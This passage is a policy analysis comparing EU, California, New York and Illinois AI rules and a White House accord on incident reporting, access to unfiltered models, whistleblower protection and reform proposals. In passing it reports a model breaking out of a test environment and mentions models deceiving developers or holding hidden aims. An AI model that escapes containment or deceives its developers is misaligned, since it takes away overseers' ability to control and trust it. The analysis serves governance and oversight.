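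The duty to report incidents is narrower still. It applies only when someone has already been harmed or when a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The developer then has 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in either state if lives are in imminent danger. The contractors who used a stolen key to reach Mythos Preview didn't take its weights or hurt anyone, so neither law would have required a report.

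Europe's Code covers much more. A signatory must report within two days if its model's involvement led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, within ten for a death, and within 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. Indirect involvement is enough, so the requirement can apply even when a person directed the whole attack.

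### Versions, exemptions and evaluators

One line of the Code comes closest to a rule on differential access. It requires a Model Report to describe the versions of the model that are on the market "and/or used", including how their safeguards differ. Anthropic would therefore have to tell the AI Office that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have different filters. It should arguably also disclose a helpful-only version that only its staff use. It is less clear whether the requirement covers exempting certain accounts from a classifier, because the model itself doesn't change. The AI Office could settle this by stating that a model with a different set of filters counts as a different version.

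SB 53 requires a company to publish any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on a model's use when it deploys the model. A company that has turned off its filters for 500 accounts can comply by telling the public what the filters block, without mentioning those accounts.

The Code treats vetting mainly as a safeguard, with limiting access to vetted users as one example. It covers outside evaluators in more detail. Developers must give them free access to test the most capable version of a model on the market, its written reasoning if available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. Developers must also publish their criteria for choosing evaluators. They may not train their models on the evaluators' tests without permission or punish evaluators for good-faith findings, and they normally may not delay publication by more than 30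 business days.

These terms are strong for evaluators who are given access, but the Code requires access only for an "adequate number" of evaluators, so no particular organisation is entitled to it. Apollo had no exemption from Fable 5's AI-development filters in mid-2026, but that alone doesn't show that Anthropic broke the Code. The required access also covers only versions that correspond to a model on the market, which again excludes a model like Model 2.

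### Whistleblowers

If a company doesn't have to report something, the authorities may hear about it only from an employee. SB 53 protects employees who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with officers and directors every quarter, withholding each report from anyone accused in it.

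But SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed it, one of which removed contractors. A contract red-teamer who reported in 2026 that the biology filters were off would have had no protection under SB 53, although contractors were the people most likely to notice. Employees without those responsibilities keep California's general protection for reporting suspected lawbreaking, which helps only if the conduct is illegal.

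The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. The Code mentions protection for anyone who passes on information from their work, which would include contractors, but only as one example of a healthy attitude to risk. EU whistleblower law applies separately.

### Company frameworks as enforceable promises

The leading developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all set capability thresholds at which the company must tighten its security and controls on release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* objects that such frameworks specify what a developer must do as its models improve, but contain little about who may then use the dangerous abilities.

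Anthropic's October 2024 plan is a partial exception, because the company would assess a partner before adjusting the filters. The frameworks have also begun to cover internal use. OpenAI's April 2025 version applied to significant agents used only by its own staff, and in September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments. These changes are aimed more at dangerous models than at employees who might misuse them.

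SB 53 now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if they don't. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

A specific promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. A company that promises to log every session with a helpful-only model breaks the law if it misses some, but a violation is hard to prove if the company promises only "appropriate access controls." New York's RAISE Act reduces this problem by requiring companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires only a description of their approach. In both states, a company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

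Both laws set a useful standard for redactions. A company that redacts a required document must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

### The AI accord

Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that in late September the heads of leading AI companies met President Trump and endorsed self-regulation over government oversight. The accord follows the same approach. On December 3, officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss how to carry it out. CNA (2026) reports the dates that the White House announced:

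- By December 31, 2026, the companies will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. They will also announce a process for internal controls that monitor their models' alignment and keep the models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By January 31, 2027, they will have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and will aim to have an independent committee of the board review their compliance.

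The announced terms don't limit what a person may do with an unfiltered model. The controls would apply if Claude broke out of a test environment, as it did in the summer, but not if it attacked a hospital because an employee told it to.

The external auditor could still discover human misuse. To judge whether a model acted unexpectedly, an auditor has to know what someone asked it to do, and the logs that record this may also show who asked and which filters were off. The companies will decide whether the auditor's contract covers these questions, unless the government requires it. The accord's auditors should begin work a year before the Illinois audits. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that Illinois auditors must have no financial conflicts and must assess internal controls, and that the company must publish a summary and a redacted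 report.

### Three situations

The table applies the rules to the contractors' mistaken exemption and to two invented cases. In one, a chief executive uses a helpful-only model to plan how to mislead the board. In the other, an employee of a vetted security firm uses the firm's access to attack a hospital. The first row assumes the developer has signed the Code.

| Rule | Contractors exempted by mistake | Executive using a helpful-only model | Vetted customer misusing access |
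|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Updated Model Report, if the mistake undermines the company's safety argument | Report should mention the version, but not the executive's requests | Incident report within 2 to 15 days if serious harm follows |
| SB 53 | No incident report, but a possible penalty for breaking the framework or misstating the risk | Nothing, unless the framework restricts such use | Report within 15 days, but only for a catastrophe of a listed kind |
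| RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California, with higher penalties for repeat violations | As in California | Same test, but within 72 hours |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Auditor might find the exemption | Auditor might find weak controls on the version | Auditor might find weak vetting |
| AI accord | No announced term applies | No announced term applies | No announced term applies |

SB 53 was in force for the last few months of the contractors' exemption, which lasted until April 2026. If Anthropic's framework at the time committed the company to vetting exempt users, California could argue that it broke that commitment. The state could also argue that the February risk assessment was misleading because it listed vetting as a protection. SB 53 excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic's good faith seems clear, since it hadn't noticed the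 problem, but it is harder to say whether it was reasonable to rely on vetting without checking who was exempt.

More simply, the Code lists a near miss as a possible reason to update a Model Report, and the company must send the AI Office a confirmed update within five business days. Anthropic later decided that the risk had been higher than it thought, so an update seems appropriate even though nobody was hurt.

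The executive's case shows how little the laws cover abuse of power. SB 53 covers deaths, injuries and property damage, but specifically excludes a fall in the value of a company's shares. The Code's security rules require protection against insider threats, but they are meant to prevent theft and unauthorised access, and the chief executive may have authorised her own access. She may face punishment under ordinary company law for deceiving the board, but only if someone discovers the deception. An employee who discovered it could not use SB 53's anonymous channel, which is only for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of that law.

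Whether the developer must report the customer's attack depends on the jurisdiction. The Code would probably require a report within five days, or two if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. SB 53 would probably require none, because a person directed the attack. If the customer instead got expert help with a pathogen and more than 50 people died, the developer would have to report to California too. Under all of these rules, the developer would face a penalty only for some failure beyond trusting the wrong customer, such as hiding the incident or ignoring its own vetting rules.

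### Proposals for reform

On November 18, California published recommendations for AI safety legislation beyond SB 53, including safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and powers to respond to emergencies, as Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safeguards and the government checks their claims. It recommends that California build up outside evaluation and make sure officials learn of serious incidents. Under SB 53, the state receives summaries of internal risk, but the Office of Emergency Services has no power under the law to inspect the underlying logs.

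*MAIAM*, from September 2026, is more ambitious. Independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, would sort AI systems into three tiers and set the conditions of access to each. They would assign a system's tier by this rule:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, domain, usage)

Each term is the system's tier, from 1 to 3, on one criterion. "Domain" refers to the stakes in the field where people use the system, and "usage" to its declared purpose. A moderately capable model might score 2 on everything except autonomy. If it can act for long periods with little supervision, it scores 3 on autonomy, so the whole system belongs in Tier 3, where only vetted organisations and purposes qualify and the operator logs every use.

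This proposal has the strength of taking decisions about access away from the companies that profit from them. But it sorts models by what they can do, with little allowance for filters. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so both would probably belong in Tier 3. Good safeguards could ease the conditions within that tier but couldn't move Fable 5 to a lower one. Members of the public who now use a filtered version of a leading model would have to use a weaker model instead, which would widen the gap between them and privileged users. The proposal also covers only people downstream of the developer, not the developer's own staff.

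Apollo recommends that each company write an internal usage policy stating who may use its most advanced models and under what conditions, with levels of access based on need and perhaps security clearance. One team would monitor internal use, and a separate board would oversee decisions about it. Before employees started using a model, the company would prepare a system card for cleared staff and relevant government agencies. The company would also plan with governments for emergencies and test its models for hidden aims. Apollo takes some of these ideas from industries that handle dangerous pathogens, chemicals and pesticides, where rules limit access inside an organisation as well as sales outside it.

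This fits the problem of unfiltered models better than *MAIAM* does, but Apollo addresses its recommendations to the companies, and a board that answers to the chief executive can't restrain her. SB 53 could partly remedy this, because the attorney general could enforce Apollo's usage policy if a company put it into its published framework. Few companies will do this voluntarily while rivals with vaguer frameworks face less legal risk, so a legislature would have to require such a policy from all of them.

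Smaller amendments would fix the worst gaps sooner. California and New York could define internal use to include contractors, require reports of near misses, and cover cyberattacks that a person directs. California could also restore whistleblower protection for contractors. New York may not need a new law to find out how many people have filters off, because the RAISE Act lets its regulator consider further reporting requirements. Starting in 2027, the regulator could ask every large developer to report that number regularly and say who approved the exemptions.
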